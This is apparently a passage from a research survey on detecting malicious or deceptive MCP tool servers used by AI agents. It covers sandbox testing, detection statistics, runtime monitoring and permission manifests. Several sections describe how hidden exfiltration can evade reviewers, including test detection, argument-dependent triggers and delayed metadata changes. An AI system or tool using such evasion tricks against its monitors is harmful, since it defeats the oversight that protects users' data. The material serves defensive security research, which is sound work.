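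| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network use declared | 5 | 14 |
| Network use not declared | 4 | 10 |

Four of the 14 repositories that declared no network use showed signs of it. One contained a desktop configuration tool whose metadata suggested no network access, but the monitor recorded blocked connections to an outside host that supports a browser. The connections may well have been routine, and Tan and colleagues treat this as an incomplete description and do not present it as a vulnerability.

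In the other cases, the labelling program may have misread a description or missed a tool that the developer registered in an unusual way. SandScope also counts a request that only appears in a tool's output as network activity. Even if all four descriptions were incomplete, the sample is too small to give a useful rate, since the exact 95% interval for 4 out of 14 is 8% to 58%.

The top row shows that the scan triggered network use in only five of the 19 repositories that openly declared it. Because the scan missed about three-quarters of the declared network use, it cannot establish that the ten repositories where it detected none never use the network. Some tools probably needed a login or a particular argument before they would contact anything.

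### What the studies leave out about deceptive authors

Tan and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who plants text in something an honest tool reads, and treat malicious tools as a secondary threat. In their test on 30 small programs with known behaviour, SandScope flagged 16 of the 18 it should have flagged and none of the 12 harmless ones.

The two programs that SandScope missed both imitated malware contacting its controller. Their output did not reveal the contact in a form that SandScope recognised, and the prototype does not capture all network traffic. These are the test cases most like the file-search tool's hidden upload. A monitor that runs outside the server's process and logs every connection would be better at detecting them.

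SandScope recognised canaries (planted data) after simple changes, such as common text encodings, but it cannot match data that a tool has encrypted, compressed or summarised. Tan and colleagues therefore treat a match as evidence that data reached the output, but draw no conclusion when there is no match.

Their study does not measure how often comparing a tool's description with its behaviour catches an author who is trying to hide an effect. Huang and colleagues come closer because their detector, Connor, runs the tools, but its high score depends on how well the malicious servers they built imitate a determined attacker.

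A researcher could test this comparison directly by running all the Trojan tools that Hu and colleagues made for *MalTool* in a sandbox and comparing the logs with the original descriptions. Doing the same for the unaltered tools would measure false alarms. The test would not cover harmful effects that occur only on some calls, because the harmful code in these tools runs on every call.

### Getting a server to run

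A reviewer cannot observe a server that will not start. Chen and colleagues built MCPZoo, the collection of live servers on which they ran eight scanners, by having language-model agents install each server, read the error messages and try again, up to five times. This worked for 37,288 of 64,611 servers (57.7%). Even among projects that supplied a README, a configuration file and a recipe for building a container, only 19.6% ran without changes.

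External dependencies caused 63.6% of the failures. Some servers needed access keys for an online service, and others needed an existing system to control. A server for a company's email or cloud account is therefore harder to test than a unit converter, though it probably has access to more valuable data.

MCPZoo counts a server as running if it completes the opening exchange and returns a valid tool list, even if some of its tools don't work. A tool called without a login may return an error before it runs the code a reviewer needs to observe, and a log of that call would show nothing suspicious. A thorough reviewer therefore needs test accounts with invented contents, which take time to set up for each service.

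Running a server does not guarantee a better verdict than reading its code. Tencent's A.I.G, one of the scanners Chen and colleagues tried, has one mode that reads code and another that interacts with a live server.

| A.I.G mode | Sampled alerts that were correct | Known vulnerable servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code | 49 of 86 | 16 of 34 |
| Interacts with the server | 13 of 125 | 2 of 34 |

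These results concern accidental flaws, not hidden effects, but they show that testing a live server is useful only if the scanner triggers the relevant behaviour and interprets it correctly. By contrast, the dynamic analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) flagged all nine servers in a deliberately vulnerable collection, while its static analyser missed the seven written in JavaScript. A static analyser has to support the language a server is written in, but a sandbox can run a program in any language. The collection contained no harmless servers, so the test could not measure false alarms.

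### What a reviewer can see from each position

A reviewer who reads only the exchange between a model and its tools can miss what the tools do on the machine. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) tested tools by giving an agent prompts and planted sensitive data, then searching the chat logs for calls that passed this data to a network tool. This method can detect a model passing on a secret, but it would not detect the file-search tool's upload, because the log would contain only an ordinary search and a list of files.

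With a local server, the reviewer controls the machine and can see every file change, process and connection, but can't see the contents of an encrypted connection without decrypting it. Those contents matter because a hidden copy of an email can travel in the same request as the legitimate one, as it did with the postmark-mcp package.

With a remote server, the reviewer sees only the request and the reply. If a remote PDF converter receives a document and returns the text, the traffic matches its description, but the reply doesn't show whether the operator kept, sold or deleted the document. A canary, such as a planted document containing a password for an account that nobody should use, can occasionally help. A later login attempt shows that somebody has misused the password, but the absence of an attempt doesn't show that the operator handled the document properly.

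Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers from this position. Over four scans in July 2026, Padilla found 640 live MCP servers on the public internet and ran a full set of tests on 414 of them. The work led to 68 vulnerability reports. Most of the tests look for weaknesses an outsider could exploit, and none checks whether a tool does what its description says.

Padilla could sometimes infer a connection that was not visible. One server had a tool that fetches any web address the caller supplies. When Padilla supplied an address that exists only inside a cloud provider's network, the reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison address. The delay suggested that the server had tried to connect. The inference was possible because Padilla chose the destination and the tool waited for it. With a hidden upload, an outsider does not choose the destination, and the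 tool does not wait for it.

Padilla's tests also cover changes to the tool list. The program requests the list, waits 30 seconds or calls one tool, and requests the list again. This would catch a server that changes its descriptions immediately, but not the server that Fogel described, which changed its metadata only after three calls.

Test results for remote servers go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered three days later. Some may have moved to new addresses, where users could not link them to their earlier results.

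### Effects that occur in few calls

A hidden effect need not occur every time. If it occurs independently in a share $p$ of calls, the probability that $n$ test calls all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of calls with the effect | 10 test calls miss it | 100 test calls miss it | 1,000 test calls miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
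| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the file-search tool uploaded one query in 1,000, a reviewer who made 100 calls would have about a 90% chance of seeing no uploads. The reviewer would need 2,995 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At one call per second, that would take 50 minutes for one tool, or about 35 years of machine time for the roughly 370,000 tools in MCPZoo. A registry could spread this over many machines, but calls to outside services incur fees and are subject to rate limits.

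The same formula shows what a clean test rules out. Suppose a reviewer makes $n$ calls and sees no hidden effect. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 calls in which the effect does not appear, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3% of calls. That could still mean up to about 300 uploads in 10,000 calls. After 3,000 such calls, the bound is about 0.1%.

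This bound assumes that the test calls are independent and that the effect is as likely in a test as in ordinary use. A deceptive author can break both assumptions. If the effect depends on the argument, 100 calls with the same argument are little better than one. A program like SandScope, which always chooses the first option in a list, could repeat a test many times without reaching the code behind the second option.

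The second assumption fails if the tool's code can detect that it is running in a test, which it may do by noticing that a sandbox has invented files or no working accounts. Let $p_{\text{test}}$ be the share of test calls with the hidden effect and $p_{\text{use}}$ the share in ordinary use. Clean test runs bound only $p_{\text{test}}$. If the code turns the effect off during tests, $p_{\text{test}}$ is zero, and even a million clean calls provide no evidence about $p_{\text{use}}$.

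The same problem can arise without any deception. A tool may send a crash report only after an error, so a reviewer whose calls all succeed will never see it. Reviewers can find such omissions more easily if they vary the arguments, cause errors deliberately and use realistic test accounts. These steps also make a test harder to recognise, but reviewers cannot calculate by how much.

### Testing once and monitoring in use

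A test before approval examines only one version of a tool at one time. A sandbox test of a clean version of postmark-mcp would not have found the hidden recipient added in a later version. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, notes that some servers load parts of their code from elsewhere while running, so even a pinned package can change its behaviour.

Continuous monitoring observes the calls that users actually make, so it doesn't rely on an outdated version of the tool or an artificial test. An alert on the file-search tool's first connection would come too late to protect that query, but the user could remove the tool before the next one.

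Monitoring also works better when many users share what they observe. If 1,000 people each make 20 searches a day, a tool that uploads one query in 1,000 would do so about 20 times on the first day. One user alone would wait 50 days on average for the first upload. The monitors could keep everyone's searches private by sharing only the addresses that the tool contacts. Sharing would help less if the tool targeted only a few users.

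The burden of monitoring connections depends on the kind of tool. An alert for every connection makes sense for a file search, which should contact nobody, but would be useless for a web browser, which contacts new addresses all day. Inspecting the contents of the traffic would give more detail, but the monitor would have to decrypt private messages and documents, which would make it a target for attackers.

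Shi and colleagues recommend that when a tool's behaviour differs from its description, the client should disable it, rank it lower or switch to a safer one. That would be reasonable if the file-search tool made a new outgoing connection. Disabling tools over minor mismatches, such as an undocumented temporary file, could remove many legitimate ones.

### Blocking undeclared destinations

A host can also block a server from connecting to any address that the user or an administrator has not approved. If the file-search tool has an empty list of approved addresses, its first attempt to upload data fails. The block works however rarely the tool attempts an upload, even if the code can recognise a test or the description is false.

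*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to MCP servers. Each server has a manifest, modelled on Android app permissions, that lists the resources it may use, such as files, network access or secrets. A separate program enforces the manifest while the server runs, without changes to the server's code.

Researchers automatically drafted manifests for popular servers from a collection of 296 and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. The developers who replied said 80.9% of the manifests were correct as written. In tests on several malicious servers, enforcing the manifests blocked most of the threats. Enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds of delay on average.

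One example is a demonstration server for Google Maps. Its descriptions look ordinary, but a function that should request details of a place from Google sends the request to a different address. If the manifest allows only Google's address, the request fails.

The protection depends on who writes the list of allowed addresses. Bühler and colleagues generate manifests from source code, which works well for honest servers. If the server is malicious, the generated manifest could include the attacker's address too, and a person would have to ask why, for example, a map tool needs it. If the server's author writes the list, the author must either request the address openly or lose the connection. The request is then an admission, which can safely be used to raise the tool's risk class.

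When a host enforces tools' declarations, an incomplete list stops honest tools from working. In Tan and colleagues' scan, four of the 14 repositories that declared no network use showed signs of it, so enforcing those declarations might have interfered with some of their functions. Developers would probably notice such failures and correct the declarations.

The class based on independent evidence, $b$, can also be based on enforced permissions. A tool that can read one folder and connect nowhere deserves a low class. If it also had general web access, it could send out everything in the folder and would deserve a higher one.

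Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that blocking cannot stop misuse of an approved permission, so it would not have stopped postmark-mcp's hidden copy. An approved cloud-storage address may host both the user's account and an attacker's. A browser tool needs access to almost any address, so a short list of approved addresses would make it useless. Shi and colleagues recommend combining limits on outgoing data with confirmation prompts for tools that change things. Prompts help with visible actions such as deletions, but not with hidden copies.

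With a remote server, data leaves over a connection the user has already approved. The host can block connections from the user's machine to other addresses, but it cannot control what the operator does with the data on the server. The host can still limit what it sends, for example by removing names from a document before conversion or refusing to pass on files from a private folder.
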